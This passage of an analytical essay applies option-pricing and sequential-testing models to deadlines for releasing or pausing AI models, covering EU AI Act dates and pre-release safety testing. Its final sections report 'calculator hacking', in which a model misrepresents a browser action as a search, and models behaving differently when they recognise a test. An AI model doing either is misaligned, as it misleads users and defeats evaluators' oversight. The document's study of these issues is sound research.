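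This reasoning fails if the limited release can cause most of the harm of a wide one, for example if a customer could steal and publish the model. It also fails if the developer ignores harm to others, because it will then underestimate the harm of the limited release. A government worried about losing the chance to pause AI development could take a comparable small step by giving an authority the power to order a halt without ordering one yet.

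Whoever sets the deadline can limit how much of a right a small act preserves. Mineral owners in Louisiana argued in court that a well should preserve rights only to the land it drains, and lost. In other states, large owners have written that limit into their leases through "retained acreage" clauses. An AI regulator could similarly let a limited release preserve only the uses that the developer has already tested, so that one early launch would not exempt everything the developer might later do with the model.

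### When a deadline makes up for another problem

Herrnstadt and colleagues simulated leases with and without a five-year deadline and a 25 percent royalty to find out whether the deadlines helped. They measured total surplus, the combined after-tax gain of the firm and the mineral owner. The table gives averages over sites of all qualities.

| Lease | Chance of a first well within five years | Total surplus |
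|---|---|---|
| No royalty, no deadline | 40.1% | $5.63 million |
| Deadline only | 60.7% | $5.49 million |
| Royalty only | 22.4% | $4.66 million |
| Royalty and deadline | 42.2% | $4.73 million |

Without a royalty, the deadline does harm because it leads firms to drill wells that they would have done better to postpone or never drill. At a site of average quality, the deadline raises the chance of drilling within five years from 30 to 90 percent and cuts the surplus from $2.60 million to $2.14 million.

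A royalty causes the opposite problem. Suppose a well costs $10 million and will produce gas worth $12 million. Drilling it would create $2 million of value, but after a 25 percent royalty the firm receives only $9 million, so it doesn't drill. Even when firms do eventually drill, the royalty makes them wait too long. In Pindyck's benchmark, a firm without a deadline waits until the gas is worth twice the cost of the well. With a 25 percent royalty, it would wait until the gas was worth 2.67 times the cost.

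With a deadline, that hurdle falls over the lease, until on the last day the firm drills if the gas is worth at least 1.33 times the cost. The best hurdle for the firm and the owner together is still 2. Because the firm's hurdle starts above 2 and ends below it, the deadline reduces some of the delay but also sometimes leads the firm to drill too early.

In the simulations, the deadline brings the chance of drilling almost back to where it would be without a royalty, but it recovers only 7.3 percent of the surplus that the royalty destroys. This is partly because firms still bunch their drilling just before the deadline, and because the deadline speeds up only the first well on a site. The deadline also doesn't correct the royalty's effect on how firms drill. Shale wells need large amounts of water to fracture the rock, and a firm that must give up a quarter of its revenue uses less water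 and gets less gas.

In the study, the deadline recovers 21.0 percent of the loss when each unit can have only one well, 17.2 percent when water is instead assumed to have no effect on output, and 42.6 percent when both conditions apply. A deadline therefore works best when there is only one decision to make and its timing is the main problem.

Even these gains depend on two assumptions. The first is that somebody can lease the site again if the firm lets its right expire. At a site of average quality with a royalty, the deadline raises the surplus from $1.71 million to $1.76 million, but the surplus with the deadline is only $0.76 million if the site's value after expiry is excluded. An AI deadline that permanently closed off a useful technology would leave no later value to include.

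The second assumption is that the firm has already signed a lease. When firms in the study can turn a lease down, a five-year deadline reduces the share that accept from 48 to 39 percent, and in the main case total surplus falls from $3.88 million to $3.77 million. A small gain remains only in the version with one well and no effect of water. A developer that expects a short window for release might likewise decide not to build the model, which could be harmful or beneficial depending on the model.

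Whether a deadline would help with AI depends on whether the developer already tends to release models too early or too late. A developer receives only part of the benefit that a model brings to the public, which is a reason to expect it to release too late, as with the royalty. But it also bears only part of the harm, which is a reason to expect the opposite. If the second effect is larger, a closing window makes the problem worse by pushing the developer to release even earlier.

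The balance looks different for a pause. A developer that pauses alone bears most of the losses, in revenue and in its lead over competitors, while other people get most of the protection. It will therefore tend to pause too late or not at all, and a date after which a pause is no longer possible could push it to act sooner. But the developer would still decide how much safety work to do during the pause, as the drilling firms decided how much water to use. A regulator who wants that work done would have to require it separately.

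## Fixed dates, random closings and dates that only raise the cost

The drilling firms in Louisiana knew what day a lease would expire and that their right to drill would end with it. The hurdle's fall near the end of the lease depends on both facts, and AI deadlines often lack one or both. Rivals don't announce years ahead when they will take a market. Many legal dates make a release more expensive without forbidding it, and legislatures sometimes change those dates.

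### A window that may close on any day

The simplest model of an unknown closing date uses a constant closing hazard h, the chance per year that a window closes if it is still open. With a hazard of 0.1, an open window has roughly a 10 percent chance of closing each year and stays open for ten years on average.

Pereira and Armada (2003), in *The Value and Timing of Shared Real Options with Random Maturity*, apply this to markets with a limited number of places. One of their examples is a franchiser that allows only so many outlets in a region. Once other firms have taken them all, a firm that is still waiting gets nothing. When only one place is left, the closing hazard changes the last term of the earlier quadratic:

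½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − (r + h) = 0

The hurdle is still bI/(b − 1). The option now has to earn h on top of the interest rate to make up for the chance that it becomes worthless. Adding h to both the interest rate and the dividend yield has exactly the same effect.

With Pindyck's benchmark numbers, the equation reduces to b(b − 1) = 2 + 50h. The table gives the resulting hurdles as multiples of cost. It also covers a holder who gets a last call, a final chance to act when the window closes.

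| Closing hazard per year | Average time until closing | Hurdle without a last call | Hurdle with a last call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never closes | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 1.46 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| 12 | 1 month | 1.04 | 1.20 |

A constant hazard of closing lowers the hurdle but doesn't make it fall over time, because a window that has been open for five years is no more likely to close in the next month than one that opened today. Miltersen and Schwartz (2007), in *Real Options With Uncertain Maturity and Competition*, also assume a constant hazard and point out that a project's value then doesn't depend on the calendar date. They acknowledge that the assumption may be unrealistic in some situations. A developer who makes it should require a smaller margin from the first day and keep to that margin while the window is open.

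A random closing with no last call can give the holder more reason to act early than a known date does. The benchmark hurdle is still 1.16 a month before a fixed expiry, but a random closing that is six months away on average lowers it to 1.10, because the holder could lose a profitable project tomorrow.

A developer will rarely know the hazard, and learning about it can raise the hurdle. Suppose it thinks hazards of 0.1 and 2 a year are equally likely. If the window is still open after a year, the chance that the hazard is 2 has dropped from 50 to 13 percent, because a window with that hazard would probably have closed. The developer should then demand a larger margin than it did at the start.

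### What a last call changes

In Pereira and Armada's model, the firm can invest at any time before the closing, but not at the closing itself. In the research projects Miltersen and Schwartz study, the owner doesn't know when the research will succeed, but can still decide on that day whether to pay the final cost and take the product. Because of this last chance to decide, the owner loses only the missed dividends by waiting, so the hurdle stays much higher.

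A last call matters most when the interest rate exceeds the dividend yield. In the earlier example of a call with a $70 strike, waiting earned more than it cost at any price below $140. With a last call, a holder who could exercise at a profit loses nothing when the window closes, so that holder should wait at any price below $140, however soon the window may close. Without a last call, a hazard of 2 a year lowers the hurdle to about $78 if the volatility is 20 percent.

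A release decision seems to lack the interest saving, so the gap should be smaller there, though still large enough to matter. Neither a rival's launch nor an emergency order that takes effect at once gives the developer a last chance to act. A law with a notice period gives more than a last chance, because after the announcement the developer holds an ordinary option with a known expiry date. Notice thus removes much of the pressure to release before the announcement and moves the rush to the weeks between the announcement and the expiry date.

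### How a random closing turns into a fixed date

Many closings come in stages. Pereira and Armada show that if a market has room for several firms, the hurdle drops each time one of them enters. If two places are left and one rival arrives per year on average, the market again closes after two years on average. In the benchmark, the hurdle is then 1.49 until the first rival arrives and 1.15 afterwards. If the market instead closed in a single step, also after two years on average, the hurdle would be 1.21 throughout.

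A bill that must pass two votes, and takes effect when it passes the second, would work the same way for a developer who can't release a model once the bill is in force. If the model is worth 1.3 times its cost, the developer should wait until the first vote and release as soon as the bill passes it, whatever the date.

Miltersen and Schwartz mention that Peter Carr used the same idea in 1998 to price ordinary American puts. His method, randomized maturity, replaces a fixed expiry date with a chain of random waits and gives the holder a final chance to exercise when the chain ends. If 100 waits average a hundredth of a year each, the total averages one year and typically differs from that by about five weeks. With more waits, the total becomes practically fixed, and the many small steps in the hurdle merge into the familiar exercise boundary. Even one random wait comes fairly close to the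 fixed-date result. If the wait averages one month and ends with a final chance to exercise, the benchmark hurdle is 1.20, compared with 1.16 for a known date a month away.

Some hazards lie between the two extremes and rise gradually, for instance as an election approaches or a rival nears the end of its training run. The hurdle then falls gradually too, and it falls late only if most of the risk of closing comes late.

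### Closings that reach released models, and closings that nobody sees

All these results assume that whoever acts before the window closes keeps what they gained. That holds for a gas well but may not for an AI model, because an authority that can block a release can often also withdraw a model from the market.

In the benchmark without a closing hazard, a firm invests when a project's yearly benefits reach 8 percent of its cost. If a hazard of 0.1 a year threatens only unreleased models, this threshold drops to about 6 percent. If the same event would also end the benefits of a released model, the threshold rises to about 20 percent, because the developer has to recover its cost before a recall. The rise is smaller if part of the cost is continuing harm, which a recall would stop, but the threat of a recall is still not a reason to hurry.

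A developer deciding whether to pause may also not notice that the window has closed. Suppose a pause helps only as long as no rival has stolen the developer's methods, and the developer can't tell whether a theft has occurred. If it pauses after a theft, it bears the whole cost and gets no protection. With a hazard of 0.1 in the benchmark, the hurdle starts at 1.19 times the cost of pausing and rises by about 10 percent a year, reaching almost twice the cost after five years. This hurdle applies to what the pause would be worth if the window were still open. The risk of an unnoticed closing is therefore a strong reason to pause early, but that reason weakens every year.

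### A date that only raises the cost

Many legal dates don't end the right to act. Suppose the right to invest never expires, but the cost rises from 1 to c on a known date. After that date, the ordinary benchmark applies to the new cost, so the hurdle is 2c. Below the hurdle, the option is worth V²/4c. Just before the date, a holder who can invest for V − 1 should do so if this is more than the option will be worth afterwards. If the cost rises by 20 percent, the hurdle at that moment solves

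V − 1 = V²/4.8

which gives about 1.42. Immediately after the date, it jumps to 2.4.

| Cost after the date | Hurdle just before | Hurdle just after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.82 | 2.02 |
| 1.05 | 1.64 | 2.10 |
| 1.20 | 1.42 | 2.40 |
| 2.00 | 1.17 | 4.00 |
| No longer possible at any cost | 1.00 | – |

The hurdle falls to break-even only when the right is lost completely, so a developer who treats a compliance date as the last chance to release will act on too small a margin. But even a 1 percent rise in cost lowers the hurdle from 2 to 1.82, because a holder near the hurdle gains almost nothing by waiting, and a slight penalty is enough to make acting now the better choice.

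The pattern of investment also differs from the one around an expiring right. A holder whose project is worth 1.5 times the old cost should invest just before the cost rises 20 percent. A holder that misses the date should go back to waiting until the project is worth 2.4 times the old cost. Investments would likely cluster before the date, stay low for a while after it, and then gradually recover.

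Holders of stock options face something similar when a company pays a dividend on a single day instead of continuously. Suppose a call with a $70 strike has a month left, the stock will pay $3 tomorrow, and no other dividend is due before expiry. With 6 percent interest and 20 percent volatility, the holder should exercise today if the stock is above about $71. After tomorrow, the holder has no reason to exercise before expiry at any stock price. A 30-cent dividend would never justify early exercise, because waiting a month saves 35 cents in interest on the strike. The benchmark has no such minimum dividend, because its holder loses dividends every day.

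The terms can also worsen because competition begins. Pereira and Rodrigues (2013), in *Investment Decisions in Finite-lived Monopolies*, study a firm that will lose its protection from competitors but keep its right to enter the market. Whether a known end date delays investment or brings it forward depends on what else the firm keeps after that date. If the firm is still sure to be the first to enter, it can invest later than a permanent monopolist would, presumably because its profits will later shrink. If another firm could enter first, the known date brings investment forward. When the end of protection is random, the firm invests at a point between the monopoly and the two-firm case.

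### A date that may be moved

Suppose the right will end on a known date unless an authority extends it, and the holder has to decide just before learning whether it will. If the chance of an extension is p and an extension would remove the date altogether, waiting is worth pV²/4 in the benchmark, so the hurdle is the solution to V − 1 = pV²/4. The hurdle is 1.17 with an even chance of an extension, the same as if the cost doubled, and 1.52 with a 90 percent chance.

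Those figures are upper limits, since most extensions only set a later date. If an extended right were certain to end 16 months later, the hurdle on the original date would be about 1.06 with an even chance of an extension and about 1.2 with a 90 percent chance. But an authority that has extended a deadline once may do so again, and each further extension that holders expect raises the hurdle toward those limits.

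The same reasoning applies to a date that only raises the cost. If a 20 percent increase has an even chance of being put off indefinitely, the hurdle just before the date is 1.55 rather than 1.42.

The timing of the announcement also matters. If the authority will decide a week before the date, a holder can usually wait for the decision and still act in time. The hurdle stays high until the announcement and drops suddenly if the authority refuses. If the decision might come too late to act on, the holder has to guess what it will be when choosing whether to act.

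### The dates in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains several kinds of date. It took effect in stages from August 2024, and its general date of application was August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the dates shortly before they arrived. The table follows that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

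| Rule | Applies from | If already on the market | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Models from before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 | Rise in cost |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Systems from before that date have until December 2, 2026 | Rise in cost |
| Ban on systems for sexual deepfakes without consent and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | No exemption | Known closing that also reaches released systems |
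| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | Exempt until the design changes significantly | Rise in cost, already moved |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) | Exempt until the design changes significantly | Rise in cost, already moved |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) is the source for the old date for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

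None of these dates ends a developer's right to release an ordinary frontier model. Frontier models are general-purpose models, meaning they can serve many purposes. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), the developer of a general-purpose model has to supply technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models have additional duties. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

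A developer should count only the costs that depend on when or whether it releases a model. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. If a duty applies whether or not the model is released, it gives the developer no reason to release earlier or to hold back.

The pressure a date creates also depends on how long earlier models stay exempt. Suppose compliance adds 20 percent to the cost of a release. A permanent exemption for earlier models would lower the benchmark hurdle to 1.42 times the total cost just before the date. An exemption that only postpones the compliance expense by two years saves about 8 percent of that expense in interest, so the hurdle would fall only to about 1.8. But frontier developers replace their models quickly, and a two-year exemption is as good as a permanent one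 for a model that will retire within two years. Such a developer also loses far more from delay than the benchmark assumes, so its hurdle is probably close to break-even and has less room to fall.

The exemption for high-risk systems lasts longer and resembles a Louisiana gas lease, where one well kept the rights to a whole drilling unit. If a provider has lawfully put "at least one individual unit" on the market before the date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. A significant design change ends the exemption. Providers therefore have a reason to sell one copy early and then avoid significant changes, even if they later find a possible improvement in testing.

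The Act also allows for random closings. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who was asked in September 2026 about break-ins by OpenAI's agents. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Nobody can predict when such a decision would come, and it would apply to models already in use, so it gives developers little reason to hurry and some reason to test longer.

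### How the high-risk date moved

The Commission proposed the postponement on November 19, 2025. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules for listed high-risk uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were available, and the rules for regulated products twelve months after. The latest possible start dates were December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Under that plan, companies would have faced a random date with long notice, which is more generous than a last call.

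Negotiations on the proposal broke down on April 28 and 29, 2026 (AgentScout, *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker*, 2026), which left the August date in doubt. The final regulation dropped the link to standards and made the two latest dates fixed. It appeared on July 24 and took effect on July 27 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the old deadline.

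In May 2026, a provider of a high-risk system had to plan for the rules starting either in three months or more than a year later. The option model suggests that a provider that thought a postponement was likely should have kept most of its usual margin and put off any release it could still make in July.

The regulation attributes the change to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. It also directs the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". That makes a second postponement less likely. But if the standards are late again in autumn 2027, companies will probably expect another extension, and the new date will put less pressure on them than a firm one would.

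### Whether companies rushed or held back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the EU AI Act's cutoff for general-purpose models. Models released before the cutoff got a longer transition, and Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* had pointed out this advantage for models and modified versions of them. Perhaps GPT-5 wasn't ready, or perhaps OpenAI expected to comply anyway and gave the longer transition little weight. One release can't settle whether the date put strong pressure on developers to release early, but this one is hard to reconcile with a general rush.

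The evidence is better on models that companies withheld. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, and the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented a release.

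That result is weak evidence about the Act's later effects. The data include only ten months in which the duties for general-purpose models applied, and none in which the Commission could enforce them. If a company had hurried a release everywhere at once, the comparison with the United States would not show it.

The data protection cases fit the option model differently because the law had no approaching date that made waiting more expensive. Developers were unsure how regulators would apply it to language models, so they had a reason to wait for clarification. GovAI reports that delays became less common and suggests that clearer rules may be one reason. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

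American export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and a restricted version of Mythos. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. This closing affected models already on the market, so releasing them earlier would not have protected them.

OpenAI launched its Dots agents on September 29, 2026, after enforcement had begun. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reports that OpenAI excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK and gave no date for their access. Business Premium customers could use Dots everywhere. Stegmüller's *ChatGPT* reports that by early December OpenAI had opened them to Plus and Pro subscribers in Germany and other European markets. The AI Act isn't an obvious explanation for the delay, because it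 doesn't apply in Switzerland or the UK and the business accounts worked inside the EU from the start.

The clearest bunching around an AI Act date involves summaries of training data. Developers had been required to publish these for new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more developers had submitted summaries. AIAL found 39 and judged that another 20 were still missing, not counting older models, which have until 2027. Many developers thus seem to have waited to publish until they could be fined.

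## When waiting means testing for safety

A developer that knows when a rule takes effect may still not know whether its model is safe. Unlike the holder of a stock option, who can see the stock's price at any time, the developer can only estimate the probability that its model is safe and revise that estimate as test results come in. The threshold for release is therefore a probability instead of a price, and a deadline matters because it cuts off tests that could still change the decision.

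### The break-even belief

Suppose that releasing a model brings a gain G if the model is safe and a loss L if it is unsafe, and that never releasing it brings nothing. If p is the probability that the model is safe, the expected net gain from releasing it is

pG − (1 − p)L

If releasing a safe model gains G and releasing an unsafe one loses L, a developer expects to break even when its probability that the model is safe is p = L/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 9, this break-even belief is 0.90. A developer that is 95 percent sure its model is safe expects to gain 0.50 by releasing it, and one that is only 85 percent sure expects to lose 0.50.

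If the loss is 999 instead of 9, the break-even belief is 0.999, so the developer can accept only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is unsafe, rather than 1 in 10. Two developers with the same test results can therefore disagree about a release simply because they disagree about how bad a failure would be.

The same calculation applies to a pause. With the first set of numbers, pausing gives up a gain of 1 if the model is safe and avoids a loss of 9 if it is dangerous, so a pause breaks even when the probability of danger is 10 percent.

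### One more test

Now suppose the developer has time for one more test, which 95 percent of safe models and 50 percent of unsafe models pass. Running it delays the release, which reduces all later gains and losses by 10 percent.

Take a developer that is 95 percent sure. If the model passes, its belief rises to 97 percent. If the model fails, its belief drops to 66 percent and it doesn't release. Waiting for the result is worth

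0.9 × (0.95 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.50 × 9) = 0.61

Releasing immediately is worth 0.50, so the developer should wait even though its belief is already above break-even. The hurdle is the belief at which the two choices are worth the same:

p − 9(1 − p) = 0.9 × [0.95p − 0.50 × 9(1 − p)]

The solution is about 0.97. It remains about 0.97 if delay reduces only the gain and leaves the harm at full size.

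Odds make the pattern easier to see. A belief of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the model is safe, and the hurdle of 0.97 means odds of about 34 to 1. In general, for this test,

hurdle odds = (L/G) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.50)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 3.8 × L/G

Being able to test first multiplies the odds of safety the developer needs for immediate deployment by 3.8, whatever the stakes. With L = 999, the developer needs odds of about 3,800 to 1, or a belief of 0.9997 that the system is safe, to skip the test.

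If no test can finish before the window closes, the hurdle falls to 0.90 but no lower, just as the widget factory's hurdle fell to break-even when the lease ran out.

The relevant deadline is the last day a test can start and still finish in time. If the test takes six weeks and gives no partial results, the hurdle drops to break-even six weeks before the window closes.

The probability of danger needed to justify an immediate pause also falls when a test result can't arrive in time. Suppose the same test will soon flag half of all dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones, and waiting for the result reduces both the losses a pause would prevent and the losses it would cause by 10 percent. The developer should then pause immediately only if it thinks the model is more than 16 percent likely to be dangerous. If the result can't arrive in time, the threshold is 10 percent.

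### Two boundaries that meet at the deadline

A developer that can run several tests also has to know when to give up. Further testing is pointless if passing every remaining test would still leave the developer's belief below 0.90. The table shows both limits for repeated tests of the same quality, assuming the results are independent.

| Tests that can still finish | Give up below | Release at once above |
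|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.974 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.972 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.972 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The lower limit rises steadily, while the upper limit barely moves until the last test and then falls. These tests are so informative that missing even one is a serious loss.

Gapeev and Peskir (2004), in *The Wiener sequential testing problem with finite horizon*, solved the version in which evidence arrives continuously. An observer watches a signal that drifts at one of two known rates, obscured by Brownian noise, and incurs a fixed penalty for each unit of observation time. The observer must decide which rate is true by a set date, and each kind of mistake has its own penalty. The best rule is to keep watching while the estimated probability that accepting is correct lies between two curves, one for accepting and one for rejecting. The curves get closer as the date approaches and meet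 where the expected penalties for accepting and rejecting are equal. If the penalty is 9 for wrongly accepting and 1 for wrongly rejecting, they meet at a probability of 0.90.

The assumption of two known rates is strong for AI, because a model can be unsafe to many degrees. *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion* (2015) allows the observer to start with any spread of beliefs about the drift. A pair of equations still determines the two boundaries completely when there is a fixed deadline, but the paper left open whether its equations for the case without a deadline have only one solution.

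In both of these problems the observer earns nothing for a correct answer, so neither is quite a release decision. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer who can accept a reward, good or bad, at any time before a deadline that may be random. Watching is free, so rejecting early has no advantage and the observer needs only a boundary for accepting. The paper proves that, after reweighting the probabilities, this problem is an American call option. The parts match as follows.

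| American call | Testing before release |
|---|---|
| Asset price | Expected gain divided by expected loss, pG/((1 − p)L) |
| Strike | 1 |
| Dividend yield | Rate at which the gain shrinks with delay |
| Interest rate | Rate at which the loss shrinks with delay |
| Volatility | How much the testing reveals per unit of time |

Using a ratio also removes the problem of an uncertain strike if the developer knows L. The earlier hurdles for the call with no interest apply as multiples of the break-even odds on each date. In the earlier example that used yearly rates as weekly ones, delay would lose 4 percent of the gain each week, and a week of testing would typically move the odds by a fifth, for example from 10 to 1 to 12 to 1. The hurdle would be a belief of 0.93 with no deadline, 0.92 with a week left and 0.91 with 14 hours left.

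If rivals release similar models and the developer's gain falls by half while the possible harm stays at 9, the break-even belief rises from 0.90 to 0.95. In three of the examples that Campbell and colleagues compute, the good reward tends to disappear sooner than the bad one, just as a strong job candidate gets other offers sooner than a weak one. In the first example, the break-even belief, judged by the signal alone, rises from 0.50 to 0.65. In all three, the acceptance boundary rises for most of the period and falls steeply only near the end. A shrinking gain can therefore raise the evidence required as the deadline approaches, until losing the chance to test further outweighs that effect.

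### When learning takes only time

If nobody is testing the model or studying its risks, the developer's belief doesn't change and the waiting premium disappears. The hurdle is then 0.90 whether a year or an hour is left. A developer that is 95 percent sure should release immediately, because delay only costs it money. One that is 85 percent sure should not release at all, and a longer window won't help unless it uses the time to repair the model.

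Whether waiting teaches anything is the main difference between two economic models of AI adoption. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, society learns simply because time passes. The new technology might cause a disaster, and the belief μ that it will do so falls for as long as no disaster arrives:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming. In the numerical example, the belief μ that one is coming starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent.

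In the model, the economy has many sectors, and each can adopt the new technology at any time. If a disaster strikes, half of the sectors that have adopted it can't go back, and those sectors suffer damage of one to five times their output. The best plan is for the sectors with the least potential damage to adopt first and for the others to follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely. If annual growth is 2.6 percent with the new technology and 2 percent with the old one, the first sector should adopt after about 18 years, and full adoption takes a little over 40 years.

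Raising the growth rate of the new technology to 3.8 percent brings the first adoption forward to about year nine but delays full adoption to almost year 60. Full adoption comes later partly because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also makes distant benefits larger relative to near ones, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total. These dates depend heavily on inputs that Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge are very uncertain. The first adoption comes late partly because the two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters would gain almost nothing.

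Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In the release example, a developer that bears 1 of the 9 units of harm has a private break-even belief of 0.50, so it would release a model it thinks is slightly more likely to be safe than not. One remedy in the paper is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets firms use the technology where potential damage is low and forbids it elsewhere until a set date. Because that date lifts a restriction, it doesn't give firms a reason to rush beforehand, as a closing window would.

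### When release itself reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns equally fast regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harm shows up only in use, so society learns nothing by waiting without adopting.

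Gans's model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted it. To match the release example, suppose that full adoption brings a net gain of 1 per period if the technology is safe and a net loss of 9 if it isn't, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first.

If the developer learns nothing from release, it breaks even when its belief that the model is safe is 0.90. If it can learn from a full release and withdraw the model after a bad result, release is worthwhile at any belief above 0.83. At 0.85, the developer expects to lose 0.50 in the first period but gain 0.77 in the second, because it will continue only if the model has proved safe.

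If the developer can't withdraw what it has released, the size of the release matters more. The best choice is then a full release above a belief of about 0.94 and no release below 0.88. In between, the developer should release to some users first. At a belief of 0.89 it should start with 44 percent of them, even though each of those users brings an expected loss in the first period. At 0.92 it should start with 65 percent, although without learning it would have released to everyone. (The thresholds printed in the working paper differ somewhat, because one has a sign error and another omits a comparison with never releasing. These figures follow from the paper's payoffs.)

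The rule that a trial with 1 percent of users has a 1 percent chance of revealing harm probably understates the value of a small trial. If an unsafe model fails once in a million conversations, three million conversations have a 95 percent chance of exposing the failure, and a popular product might reach that number with a tiny share of its users. If a trial with 1 percent of users has a 95 percent chance of revealing harm, it is the best choice at any belief between 0.39 and 0.94, even if the developer can't withdraw the model from those users.

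Such a trial avoids most of the harm that a full release could cause. But it can reveal only harms that appear at small scale. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes how people behave once it is widely used. A trial also can't reveal much about a rare catastrophe, and it is a poor way to look for one because a single failure during the trial might cause most of the harm that a full release would. And if the window for full release closes before the trial ends, the developer will learn whether the model was safe too late to release it fully.

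The two models therefore support opposite decisions about the same delay, and the right decision depends on the harm. If testers can reproduce the harm, the developer should test before release. If the harm depends on how millions of people use the AI model, the developer may learn almost nothing from private testing, and a limited release might be the only way to find out.

### How much tests reveal before release

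The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, replaced the last reply in each with one from the new model, and counted how often the new model misbehaved. They then compared the counts with how often it misbehaved after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026.

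For tracked kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, can be compared with the simulation only on categories of disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the usual tests were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and the simulation was right 92 percent of the time.

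Suppose, as a simplification, that one safety test is right 54 percent of the time and another 92 percent, for safe and unsafe models alike. If a developer is 90 percent sure its model is safe, a pass on the weaker test would raise that to 91 percent, and a pass on the stronger one would raise it to 99 percent. With the same 10 percent loss from delay, the developer would need to be 91 percent sure to skip the weaker test and 98 percent sure to skip the stronger one. A developer with poor tests thus has less reason to wait but also less chance of ever becoming highly confident that its model is safe, which is an argument for better tests.

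On average, the simulation did not beat the assumption that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can partly fix.

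Calculator hacking is also relevant to the disagreement over lab learning versus learning by doing. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a simulation would have revealed it before that model's release, but OpenAI needed users' conversations with an earlier model to run the simulation. Past releases can thus make private testing of the next model more informative, as long as people use the two models in similar ways.

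Rare failures are much harder to find. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A clean result would raise a developer's belief from 0.950 to just 0.955. To reach the break-even belief of 0.999 for L = 999, the developer would need about 40 million clean conversations in total, even if every unsafe model failed that often. Testers can look for rare failures more efficiently by choosing difficult situations, but then they have to estimate how common those situations are.

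A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it identified 98.9 to 100 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility while working. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, models with visible reasoning seemed to suspect a test in only 6 percent of the dangerous tasks they carried out step by step. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. However, *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes, and the gap might partly reflect which tasks made the model suspicious.

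Developers can check for this problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. The rates were similar, except in tests where users try to get around the model's safeguards. That is mildly reassuring, but a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

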